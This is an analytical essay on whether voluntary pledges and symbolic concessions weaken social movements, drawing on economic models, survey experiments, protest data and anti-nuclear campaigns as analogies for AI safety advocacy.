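Several scholars distrust the concept of co-optation. Lapegna avoids the word because he thinks it oversimplifies how leaders deal with the authorities above them and the members below them. The leaders in Formosa were making choices under pressure from both sides, and "co-opted" makes them sound like dupes or traitors. Holdo and Bengtsson argue that a government that needs legitimacy can get it only from a partner the public regards as independent, so it may have good reason to keep its distance from a movement. Both sides can then choose to cooperate and stay separate. Observers who call every group that accepts a meeting co-opted will miss that possibility.

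In *The inner struggle*, Guevara Fino (2025) reviews the related complaint that researchers who use the concept judge activists' authenticity by standards that have little to do with how activists experience politics. Some researchers have responded by keeping moral questions out of the analysis, but Guevara Fino wants a better way to handle them.

Part of the answer is whether officials control a movement after giving it a seat at the table. Bretterblog, a political science blog, classifies official responses to movements by whether they include or exclude the movement and whether they control it or leave it autonomous. Inclusion with control is co-optation, inclusion with autonomy is ordinary democratic participation, exclusion with control is repression, and exclusion with autonomy is marginalisation. Co-optation can therefore be distinguished from participation by asking who sets the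 agenda and whether the group can criticise the outcome without losing its seat.

Researchers could use a group's calendar to measure the share of staff time spent in meetings, and compare its demands before and after it gained access. Fewer marches alone would not show demobilization, which requires a fall in the total pressure the group applies. *More social movements or fewer?* (Goldstone, 2004) describes protest as one of several ways active groups try to influence politics, so a group may march less because it is lobbying more.

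Some movements have also worked inside the state for years without winding down. In Democracy Uprising's *How movements can maintain their radical vision while winning practical reforms*, the education scholar Rebecca Tarlau presents Brazil's Landless Workers' Movement as a model of this. She calls its approach "contentious co-governance", which means winning practical reforms from the state while resisting co-optation. This approach is mostly unavailable where an agreement gives campaigners no role, as with the White House accord.

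### Companies offer just enough

Crowding out of regulation happens when a weaker or voluntary measure reduces support for a stronger, binding one. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published the standard model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They assumed that people who want a law must first spend resources such as time, money and expertise to get organised.

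In the model, companies first decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard. The companies can therefore prevent a law by cutting pollution just enough that a campaign for further cuts is no longer worth its cost.

Suppose a strict law is worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it costs 30 and is certain to succeed. The campaign's net gain is 70. If the companies voluntarily do something worth 71, the public is better off accepting it, and the campaign stops. The companies are also better off if the voluntary measure costs them less than the law would.

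This is harmless if the companies deliver the 71. The public comes out slightly ahead and nobody spends anything on lobbying. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which such voluntary action leaves no one worse off. They also found that American companies reduced toxic releases more where conservation groups had gained members, which suggests that the threat of a campaign was partly responsible.

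But in their model the public decides whether to campaign after seeing the cuts, while with a promise on paper it has to decide before the cuts are made. If the companies promise cuts of 71 and deliver 10, the public gets 10 instead of the 70 a campaign would have brought.

Once the public noticed the broken promise, campaigning again would still be worthwhile if a campaign still cost 30. But a movement that has disbanded would have to find new staff and rebuild its lists. If that pushes the cost above 90, a campaign nets less than the 10 that the public already has, and the broken promise stands. The damage therefore depends on how quickly outsiders can detect a failure and how much it costs to start again.

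Doubt about the companies' promises gives a movement some protection. If people think the companies are equally likely to deliver 71 or 10, the offer is worth 40.5 to them, and they should carry on campaigning. Poor odds of success help the companies. If the campaign has only an even chance of success, and failure leaves the public with nothing, its expected gain is 20, and an offer worth 21 will stop it. Losing an ally in government can therefore allow the companies to stop a campaign with a much weaker offer.

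If voluntary pledges are crowding out laws, we would expect companies to offer them when a law looks likely, and support for the law to fall even among people who remain worried. Opponents of the law would probably cite the pledge as a reason to wait. Steady support for the law after an industry-wide pledge would be evidence against crowding out. However, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules.

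### Moderates and radicals

An offer rarely has the same value to everybody in a movement. Moderates who want oversight might value a company's pledge to accept audits at 71, while radicals who want the technology stopped might value it at 10. If campaigning for a strict law would bring each group a net gain of 70, the moderates should accept the pledge and the radicals should refuse it. Neither group is making a mistake, but the radicals may accuse the moderates of selling out, and the moderates may accuse the radicals of being unreasonable.

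Radicals and moderates can both lose from the split. In Granovetter's square, the radicals are the people with low thresholds, who turn up whatever happens. They need people with middling thresholds to join them before the cautious majority will come. If the moderates leave, the radicals may be stuck at 20. The moderates have to negotiate without the crowd that made the companies want to negotiate. This fits Gamson's finding that groups did better when they avoided splitting into factions.

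The radicals may also become more radical. When international organisations have opened up to critics, this has often divided the movement and pushed part of it further away. A movement split this way could have both fewer marchers and more civil disobedience.

A split does less harm if the two wings keep cooperating. The moderates can work on the details of the pledge while the radicals keep up the threat of something worse for the companies, and each makes the other more effective. That cooperation is much harder to arrange when the wings disagree about whether to accept the pledge at all.

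## What do experiments and protest records show?

Crowding out is the easiest of these explanations to test, because researchers can compare support for a law among people who have and have not heard of a voluntary measure. Most experiments of this kind have been about the environment. For street protest, researchers have only records and have to look for a fair comparison within them.

### Weak measures and support for strong ones

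*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports the experiments that come closest to testing company pledges on AI. The Stanford researchers Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that modest voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter environmental rules among voters, activists and officials. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Audubon, the American bird conservation society, helped the researchers study the activists.

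The result for activists is surprising, because committed people should be the hardest to satisfy. But they were not necessarily fooled, since dropping a campaign can be sensible when companies deliver what they offer. The finding about whole industries suggests that the White House accord, which six companies signed, should reduce demand for a law by less than a pledge from every AI developer would.

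In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on a weak government measure, a nudge, which steers people's choices without forbidding anything or charging for it. The nudge would enroll households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The strong policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later experiments the researchers instead varied the order, so that some people decided on the nudge before the tax.

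| Comparison | People compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Repeat, tax described mildly | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| Repeat, costs of the tax spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| Another repeat, costs spelled out | about 400 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
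| Same, but with a nudge about retirement saving | about 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| Order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Order varied, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Order varied, new sample | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

The green nudge lowered support for the carbon tax in every comparison, although chance could explain the gap in three of them. The pooled effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to moderate. The retirement nudge made no difference to support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. It did reduce support for a rise in the social security tax, from 59 to 41 percent, when the researchers paired the two. More than half of the graduates said they had held a job in which they influenced public policy.

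Participants seem to have overrated the weak measure. They thought the tax would hurt more than the nudge but not that it would cut emissions more, and the graduates rated the tax slightly less effective. In the last experiment, some people read how little the nudge would achieve before giving an opinion on either policy. Of these, 72 percent supported the tax, about the same as among people who considered the tax first, and 79 percent still supported the nudge. Campaigners might therefore be able to protect support for a strong law by explaining what a pledge leaves out, without opposing the pledge. The experiment made this easy, though, because nobody was arguing that the nudge was enough, whereas companies that have just signed a pledge usually argue that it is.

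All these choices were hypothetical, and participants gave their opinions soon after reading about the policies. Changing a survey answer isn't the same as leaving a movement, and people may change back when the weak measure disappoints them. The nudge was also stronger than a symbolic agreement, because it would have moved some households to cleaner power.

### Failed and partial replications

Other experiments study what people do at home. These are less directly relevant, because the weak measure is the person's own effort rather than someone else's promise, but they include the clearest evidence against a general crowding-out effect.

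In survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, published in 2017, the political scientist Seth Werfel asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Those people were then less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* presented this as a general warning about small steps. Werfel varied only whether people were reminded of their efforts, not whether they saved energy, so the result is about feeling that one has done one's share.

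*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports a similar effect among 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks", which are small rural properties in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute, respondents who first read about the importance of individual action on energy and waste were less supportive of national climate policy for farming. The effect on biodiversity policy was weaker. That fits the retirement result in Hagmann's experiments, where a weak measure displaced only a policy on the same problem.

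But *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals instead of industry. The laws that AI safety groups want would mostly impose costs on a few large companies, so if people give up strong policies mainly to avoid paying for them, an AI pledge should crowd out less support than a green nudge did. Hagmann's last experiment also suggests that cost matters. Support for the carbon tax was 73 percent among people who learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, and 60 percent among those who did not.

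The way a small step is presented may also matter. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, advises governments to present small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Amodei called the White House accord only "a start", whereas Sacks treated the job as done. If Raimi is right, their descriptions of the same one-page document could have opposite effects on support for a law.

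Researchers do not yet seem to have published an experiment testing whether telling people about an AI pledge changes their support for a law. Two surveys offer indirect evidence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to evaluate packages of AI rules whose features varied at random. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted an AI company more were less likely to support strong regulation, but this link disappeared once the analysis accounted for how risky they thought AI was. A pledge might therefore weaken support for a law by making AI seem safer. The survey can't establish that, because people who already think AI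 is safe may trust the companies for that reason.

### Protest after a concession

Protest records measure mobilization itself, so they bear more directly on the claim that agreements shrink movements. In the Mass Mobilization database, protests that received a concession lasted almost seven days on average, and those that received none lasted two. This is weak evidence that concessions prolong protests, because a longer protest gives a government more days on which to concede. Governments also choose whom to satisfy. Klein and Regan found in 2018 that protests that disrupt the economy win concessions more often than protests with political demands.

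Leuschner and Hellmeier (2024), in *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes*, tried to deal with these problems by following protests week by week. They grouped 2,587 antigovernment protests in 18 autocracies between 1991 and 2012 into 1,194 episodes, placing protests in the same episode if they happened in the same area no more than seven days apart. For each week of protest in each place, they counted the government's concessions and the protests in the following week. They adjusted for crowd size, violence on both sides, the protesters' demands, the place and the year. Each concession was associated with about 40 percent more protests the following week.

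They also compared what happened in an episode after its first concession with what happened over the same period in places without one. This deals more directly with the ordinary decline of a protest wave. If protests simply tend to fade, they fade in both groups, and the remaining difference is the estimated effect of the concession. Before further adjustments, a first concession was followed by about one extra protest a week. After all adjustments, the figure fell to 0.38, with a margin of error from just below zero to about 0.8. The more demanding test therefore also gives a positive estimate, but it leaves some doubt that there was any effect. It also can't rule out that governments conceded when they expected a protest to grow.

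The protests in this study mostly won very little. Leuschner and Hellmeier counted four responses as concessions: full acceptance of the demands, a practical step towards cooperation, a conciliatory statement, and a "neutral" response such as asking a third party to help. Neutral responses were the most common, and governments fully accepted the demands in less than 2 percent of protests. The average concession was therefore closer to a gesture than a reform, which makes the result more relevant to symbolic agreements. But conciliatory statements, the category most like a declaration, were too rare for a reliable separate estimate.

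The researchers give two explanations for the increase. One is that demands multiply during a protest. In Hong Kong in 2019, demonstrators began by asking the government to withdraw a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. By the time the government withdrew it, they also wanted free elections and an inquiry into police violence. Protesters' demands in the data were also more varied and changed more in the weeks when governments conceded.

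The other explanation is that Hong Kong's protesters distrusted the authorities and feared they would bring the bill back once the streets were empty. A 2020 security law did later allow extradition to the mainland. Assembling a new crowd is harder than keeping an existing one together, so people who expect a promise to be broken have a reason to keep protesting. The difficulty of restarting also makes a broken pledge so damaging in the economic model of crowding out, but here the protesters anticipated the problem.

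These explanations may not carry over to AI campaigns in democracies. Leuschner and Hellmeier think similar dynamics can arise there but are much stronger under authoritarian rule. Voters who can punish a government at the next election have less reason to protest to make sure it keeps its promises. The result also covers only the following week, while a movement that loses interest after an agreement would probably do so over months. And the study counts protests regardless of size, so five small gatherings would count as more than one enormous march.

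Other studies of concessions have mixed results. Leuschner and Hellmeier cite Rasler's 1996 work on the Iranian revolution, which found that a mixture of concessions and repression increased opposition activity. Rasler modelled the effects of concessions and repression, along with the spread of protest from place to place, in the year before the Shah left Iran. Repression reduced protest at first and increased it later, as protest spread. But the country was heading for a revolution, and almost anything the Shah did that year would have come before more protest, so it is hard to isolate the effect of his concessions or repression.

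In Mexico, Inclán found no increase in protest after the government made concessions on procedure to the Zapatistas, a rebel movement in the south. Hummel's work on Kyrgyzstan supports the idea that concessions calm people, since concessions there stopped protest from spreading although they had nothing to do with the protesters' original complaint.

### The American antiwar movement

The movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan is the best-documented case of people leaving before they got what they had marched for. For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, Heaney and Rojas (2011) surveyed 5,398 demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, interviewed 40 of the movement's leaders, and attended its meetings, vigils and lobbying days. The largest protest, in January 2007, drew more than 100,000 people, but by October 2009 protests were drawing hundreds, according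 to a Wall Street Journal summary quoted by Econlib (2011).

The Democrats won Congress in November 2006, and Barack Obama won the presidency two years later. According to *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a University of Michigan press release, Democrats made up 37 percent of antiwar demonstrators in January 2009 and 19 percent that November. The share who belonged to third parties rose from 16 to 34 percent. Meanwhile, Obama kept troops in Iraq and escalated the war in Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas concluded that many Democrats had marched largely against the Republicans and withdrew when their own party won.

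Heaney and Rojas separated this from ordinary decline by looking at who left. Democrats and third-party members faced the same wars, recession and weariness after years of marching. If those things had caused the decline, both groups should have left at similar rates. Heaney and Rojas also found that Democrats with stronger anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend antiwar rallies, as one would expect if party loyalty had brought them there.

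But the Democrats' departure can't directly explain most of the fall. According to the Wall Street Journal summary, they made up about 50 percent of protesters at the start and 20 percent at the end. If the largest protest had 100,000 people and a protest in late 2009 had 500, the number of Democrats fell from 50,000 to 100 and the number of other protesters from 50,000 to 400. Almost everyone else had stopped coming too. Comparing a national march with an ordinary protest exaggerates the decline, but it does so for both groups.

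Heaney and Rojas attribute the wider fall to the Democrats' withdrawal, which broke up the movement's largest coalition. The smaller and more radical groups that remained could not reach the numbers needed for a mass movement. This resembles Granovetter's square, where the loss of a few people in the middle keeps home everyone who would have joined after them.

Antiwar protests may also have declined because some protesters thought the Iraq war was nearly over, since the outgoing Bush administration signed an agreement in November 2008 to withdraw American troops by the end of 2011. In *Party in the Street* (2015), Heaney and Rojas argue that the Democrats' election victories and dislike of George W. Bush mattered more than changes in foreign policy. The decline began before the withdrawal agreement, which supports their argument. In a passage quoted by ZNetwork, they describe movement leaders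 ceasing to organise lobbying days after the 2006 elections, when they were best placed to put pressure on Congress.

The surveys could only cover people who were still attending protests, so Heaney and Rojas could not ask the absent Democrats whether they felt reassured, had moved to another cause such as health care reform, or had given up politics. Only the first would match Edelman's account of people who stop pressing because they feel safe. The movement shrank whatever the reason, but organisers would need to respond differently to supporters who felt reassured than to those who were busy with another cause.

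### Which claims the evidence reaches

The antiwar case shows that a movement can collapse well before governments change their policies. It concerns an election rather than a symbolic agreement, though, so it doesn't show that agreements lower mobilization. If a movement's members have put their hopes in a party, that party's promises may be enough to make many of them stop protesting. The AI safety movement has supporters in both American parties, which could protect it from losing everyone at once, although its Republican supporters may be especially inclined to trust an accord that Trump announces.

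Experiments and protest records differ on whether an agreement itself lowers mobilization, partly because they measure different things. People who hear of a weak measure often become less keen on a strong one, at least for a few minutes. Protesters who distrust their government tend to protest more in the week after a concession. Both could be true of AI, with an accord calming the wider public while provoking activists. An inexpensive experiment could test the effect on the public by showing a random half of a sample the text of a real pledge, then asking everyone whether they would support a law, sign a petition or give money.

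None of these studies tests whether a promise is less likely to be kept when a movement shrinks. Heaney and Rojas documented the collapse of the antiwar movement but not how that collapse affected the wars, and the movement had not ended either war while it could still draw large crowds to Washington. To test this, researchers would have to compare similar promises, including some that a movement kept monitoring and some that it did not.

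## Did nuclear agreements end the anti-nuclear movements?

Anti-nuclear movements offer a rough comparison. American campaigners against nuclear testing won a partial ban in 1963. The campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race won a resolution in the US House of Representatives in 1983, and German opponents of nuclear power won a phase-out agreement in 2000. All three movements got much less than they wanted and shrank afterwards. Only the German movement recovered soon enough to defend what it had won.

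### The test ban treaty of 1963

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested weapons in the open air, scattering radioactive dust, or fallout, over great distances. American tests in 1954 spread ash across 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance, had appeared in American wheat and milk.

*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the campaign that grew out of these fears. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) lobbied politicians and bought newspaper advertisements featuring famous supporters. The Student Peace Union drew hundreds of delegates to its conventions. Women Strike for Peace, which began in 1961, quickly organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities. These groups wanted governments to stop testing, and many of their members hoped disarmament would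 follow.

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the negotiators left out underground tests because banning them would have required on-site inspections, which worried the Soviet government. The US Senate approved the treaty overwhelmingly that September.

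The Partial Test Ban Treaty was much more than symbolic. The three governments stopped testing in the open air, where other countries could detect an explosion. But they moved their testing underground, as Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* describes. By Boyer's account, the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, and some of the explosions had fifty times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison is a little unfair because the earlier period included a moratorium of nearly three years. Still, the treaty plainly didn't slow the development of new weapons. The arms-control specialist Bernard Feld called it an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

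The three governments also promised in the treaty's preamble to keep negotiating towards an end to all nuclear tests. They set no deadline, and the United States went on testing underground until 1992.

The American campaign fell apart long before that. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, and the organisation disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16 percent, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems. Because these polls are six years apart, they can't show how much of the drop came before the treaty. The movement abroad did not shrink immediately. About 200,000 people in 13 countries joined the Easter marches against nuclear weapons in 1962, and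 about half a million in 20 countries joined in 1964, after the treaty.

### Fallout, Cuba and Vietnam

The simplest explanation for the American decline is that the treaty gave many people what they had marched for. Parents who feared strontium-90 in milk had good reason to stop protesting. They had campaigned alongside people who wanted disarmament, and after 1963 those who wanted disarmament had to continue without them. The remaining campaigners also lost their best recruiting material, because underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television to show.

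Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in January 1964 that the treaty, the end of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the thaw between the United States and the Soviet Union had all encouraged the public to turn its attention elsewhere. Boyer concedes that the decline in fear was partly rational, since war had become less likely even though the arsenals were growing. The treaty was itself part of the thaw, which makes it hard to separate their effects. But in the late 1950s public opposition to testing had usually risen when tension between the superpowers eased. If that pattern had held, the thaw would have helped the campaign.

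The Vietnam War, the usual explanation for the movement's decline, fits the later years better than the first ones. The major American escalation came in February 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union had folded. Some students had turned to Vietnam earlier, however. At the University of Wisconsin, a group founded to oppose nuclear testing dropped the issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. The war does explain why the disarmament campaign failed to recover. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, nuclear tests and disarmament shared the ninth item on a long agenda that was otherwise mostly about Vietnam. In a 1969 poll, 63 percent of Americans named Vietnam among the country's main problems and 2 percent named the danger of nuclear war.

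The movement had also been quarrelling before the treaty. In 1960 a senator accused SANE of harbouring communists, and its leaders responded by barring them. Several directors resigned, and the student branch broke away. Many young activists found SANE stuffy, and after 1963 some of them joined Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the main organisation of the radical New Left.

A 1963 SDS manifesto is unusually direct evidence that the test ban reassured activists. In it, SDS cited the treaty as a sign that the Kennedy administration understood the danger of nuclear war and would take steps to avoid it. SDS would therefore concentrate on poverty at home and American intervention abroad. These were committed activists who followed politics closely, not the unorganised public that Edelman expected vague promises to calm. They worried less about nuclear weapons but stayed politically active,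 and SDS went on to recruit tens of thousands of students.

Boyer also describes two slower influences. The government promoted nuclear power as a benevolent use of the atom, and from the late 1960s it presented its arsenal as a deterrent that would never have to be fired. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, emphasises activists' exhaustion after a decade of campaigning. But he also writes that the treaty and better relations with Moscow convinced many of them that the nuclear crisis was over.

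The treaty therefore probably contributed to the movement's decline, although largely by solving part of the problem. It is less clear whether the decline delayed a complete ban. A much smaller movement still had some influence a few years later, when it opposed a missile defense system. Boyer says that debate was mainly among specialists, and the Senate narrowly approved the system in 1969. Yet in 1972 the superpowers agreed to restrict such systems severely, and Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, counts that agreement as a win for the activists.

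### The nuclear freeze

Large protests returned around 1980, after relations between the superpowers had worsened again. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was easy to explain, and because it applied to both sides, opponents could not simply dismiss it as surrender.

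Wittner describes the freeze campaign's peak in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, the largest political rally in American history up to that time. That autumn voters approved freeze referendums in nine of the ten states that held them. The campaign's petitions gathered more than 2.3 million signatures. Support in polls averaged 72 percent in 1983, almost the same as in 1982.

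Congress endorsed a freeze but weakened its terms. In August 1982, the House rejected an immediate freeze and endorsed one that would begin only after both countries had made sharp reductions to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Supporters tried again the following spring. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, counted 42 hours of debate over six days, much of it about whether the resolution would bind the president. Shortly before the final vote, opponents won an amendment, by 221 to 203, under which the freeze would lapse if negotiators did not achieve reductions within a set time. The House passed the amended resolution by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called it "non-binding and largely symbolic".

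Both sides claimed victory. The Republican leader in the House, Bob Michel, said the pure freeze had lost. President Ronald Reagan, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), called the final text "greatly improved" but refused to support it. Twenty days after the vote, the House backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel that favoured deploying the MX, a new ten-warhead missile. Many members who had endorsed a halt to new missiles thus helped to produce one within a month. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution that autumn.

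### How the White House answered the campaign

Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes memos from the Reagan archives in which the president's staff discussed how to quieten the nuclear freeze movement. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, argued that the administration would not succeed in "co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted the campaign's language. On 16 April 1982 another official, Red Cavaney, advised against deriding freeze supporters and suggested working through the media and friendly think tanks to counter the campaign's momentum.

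The next day Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters he was with them. In May he proposed new talks on reducing long-range weapons. But in late 1982 he claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign, an accusation the FBI's own report did not support. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against incoming missiles, which let him promise safety from nuclear weapons without a freeze.

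The memos show the intention, but the effect is harder to establish. Neither the missile shield nor the House resolution had much effect on public support for a freeze in 1983. That autumn, according to Peace Magazine, about five million people worldwide joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and in November nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The American campaign's largest rally had taken place eleven months before the House vote, and Wittner dates the rapid fall in media coverage to after 1983. By the late 1980s the movement had largely disappeared from public view. The American campaign merged with SANE in 1987 to form the organisation now called Peace Action.

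Maar blames the Freeze campaign's decline partly on the missile shield and partly on the campaign's own turn towards Washington. The California referendum campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and one activist complained that it had failed to build networks that could produce 100 letters at short notice. In 1984 the Freeze campaign tried to defeat Reagan. The Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a defining issue, and Reagan won easily. The movement against the Iraq war later lost many of its Democrats when their party won, but the Freeze declined even though the party it had tied itself to lost.

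### Meyer's explanation

In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, the political sociologist David Meyer (1993) offers a broader theory of these rises and falls, using the Freeze to analyse how American political institutions cope with dissident movements. In his account, experts and politicians who are losing an argument inside government appeal to the public for help. That happened around 1980, when arms control had stalled and people who normally had some influence over nuclear policy were shut out. Organisers could then build a large coalition around a simple demand.

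The coalition breaks up once the government seems able to manage the problem again. Talks resume, the president moderates his language, and officials listen to the experts again. The experts no longer need mass protest to be heard, and protest slogans are of little use in discussing the details of a negotiation. Meyer rejects the idea that the public simply gets tired or bored, as in Downs's issue-attention cycle, because it leaves out what governments do in response. Paradoxically, a government's response to a movement makes it harder for organisers to keep people mobilised.

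This resembles Edelman's account, but Meyer does not think the response is always empty. He regards the return to arms control in the 1980s as a real result of the protests. He also says that arms control has protected the arms race, since negotiations let leaders claim to share the protesters' aims while continuing to build weapons.

Meyer's theory fits the timing of the Freeze fairly well, but it would be hard to prove wrong. Governments almost always respond in some way to a large movement, so the movement's decline will almost always follow a response. The theory also doesn't explain why protesters find a response convincing in one case and insulting in another. Critics had so little faith in Reagan's Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, or START, that they joked the name should be "STALL".

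### Did the Freeze help to bring about the INF treaty?

By the time Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, the Freeze no longer existed as a separate campaign. The treaty abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each sent inspectors to check the other. This was a substantive change, and in one respect it went further than a freeze, which would have left existing missiles in place.

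Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told him that White House officials had seen the Freeze as a threat to the weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election. Reagan changed his tone soon after the freeze resolution reached Congress. In the autumn of 1983 he himself connected the idea of eliminating all nuclear weapons to political pressure, telling his secretary of state that he might propose it if "things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue". Wittner also cites Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, met frequently with Western campaigners, and said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations.

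The objections to this argument are serious. Historians such as Paul Lettow attribute Reagan's change to his own long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had good economic reasons to cut military spending, and he stood to gain from praising Western peace groups. He also came to power after the American movement had passed its peak, and the movement played no part in his rise.

The strongest case for the protesters' influence rests on the terms of the treaty. In November 1981, after huge demonstrations in Western Europe, Reagan made a gesture towards the protesters by offering the "zero option": the United States would not deploy its new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who writes that most observers thought the offer was meant to stalemate the talks. Six years later a Soviet leader accepted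 much the same terms in a binding treaty, and the United States could hardly refuse its own proposal. European protesters deserve most of the credit for the original offer, though, since few Americans had heard of the Freeze in 1981.

The INF case therefore counts against the claim that a movement's decline makes governments less likely to keep their promises. The American protests had faded four years earlier, yet the governments went further than they had promised. That required a change of leadership in Moscow, which campaigners cannot plan on.

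### The German phase-out

The German movement began with local fights over nuclear sites. Protesters occupied land at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the authorities abandoned plans for a reactor there in 1975. Two years later the government chose Gorleben, a small town near the East German border, for storing nuclear waste. DW's *40 years of German anti-nuclear action* describes the movement as a mix of church groups, farmers, local residents, students and academics. In February 1981 about 100,000 people demonstrated against a reactor at Brokdorf, which the operators finished anyway.

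In 1998 the Greens, a party with roots in Germany's anti-nuclear movement, entered the national government as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. The new government reached an agreement with the power companies in 2000, and parliament made it law in 2002. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, the law let each plant generate a set amount of electricity before it had to close. The government expected the last plant to shut in the early 2020s. The law also banned new plants, and two old ones closed in 2003 and 2005, according to The Climate Bridge's *Germany's Nuclear Phaseout*.

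This agreement was firmer than the freeze resolution because it named the plants and set a limit for each that outsiders could measure. But most of the closures were several elections away, and a later parliament could cancel them with only an ordinary majority.

The agreement split the campaigners, with the Greens presenting it as the exit from nuclear power and critics on the left objecting that it guaranteed the plants many more years of operation. International Viewpoint's *Anti Nuclear Movement Stronger than ever weaker than before* calls the agreement a "foul compromise" and argues, with the hindsight of 2010, that the law's design made it easy for a later government to change. After the agreement the movement began to dwindle, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College.

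Germany's anti-nuclear movement never disappeared around Gorleben, where people continued to obstruct deliveries of nuclear waste. As the conservative parties began to question the phase-out, groups such as Ausgestrahlt and X-tausendmal quer used the renewed debate to rebuild national opposition. In November 2008, 15,000 activists, including senior Green politicians, tried to stop a waste transport. The World's *Revived German movement protests nuclear energy*, which describes the movement before the law changed, reported that two-thirds of Germans supported the phase-out.

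The conservatives and the pro-business Free Democrats won the 2009 election. When their plans to keep nuclear plants running longer became known, the anti-nuclear movement returned in force, and in April 2010 protesters formed a human chain 120 kilometres long. That autumn parliament nevertheless extended the life of seven plants by 8 years and of the other ten by 14, and about 40,000 people protested in Berlin.

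On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of German reactor lifetimes. The Conversation's *Why Germany ditched nuclear before coal* attributes her government's return to a 2022 exit to mass protests of 250,000 people and a shock defeat by the Greens in a state election. Both came about two weeks after the accident, so they can't explain the suspension, but they made it much harder for Merkel to treat it as temporary. Parliament voted for the exit that summer. After Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government postponed the last closures from the end of that year to 15 April 2023, when the plants shut, according to DW's *Germany shuts down its last nuclear power stations*.

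Hockenos (2011), in *Germany's nuclear endgame*, credits the exit to the movement's vitality over nearly forty years. Fukushima deserves at least as much credit for the date. But France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident. In Germany, news of the accident came five months after an unpopular decision, when organisers had recently held large protests and a party that opposed nuclear power stood to gain votes.

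### Why the German movement came back

The American disarmament movement also revived, but it took about 17 years and depended on a new proposal and many new leaders. In Germany, large protests returned less than a decade after the agreement, and some protests had never stopped.

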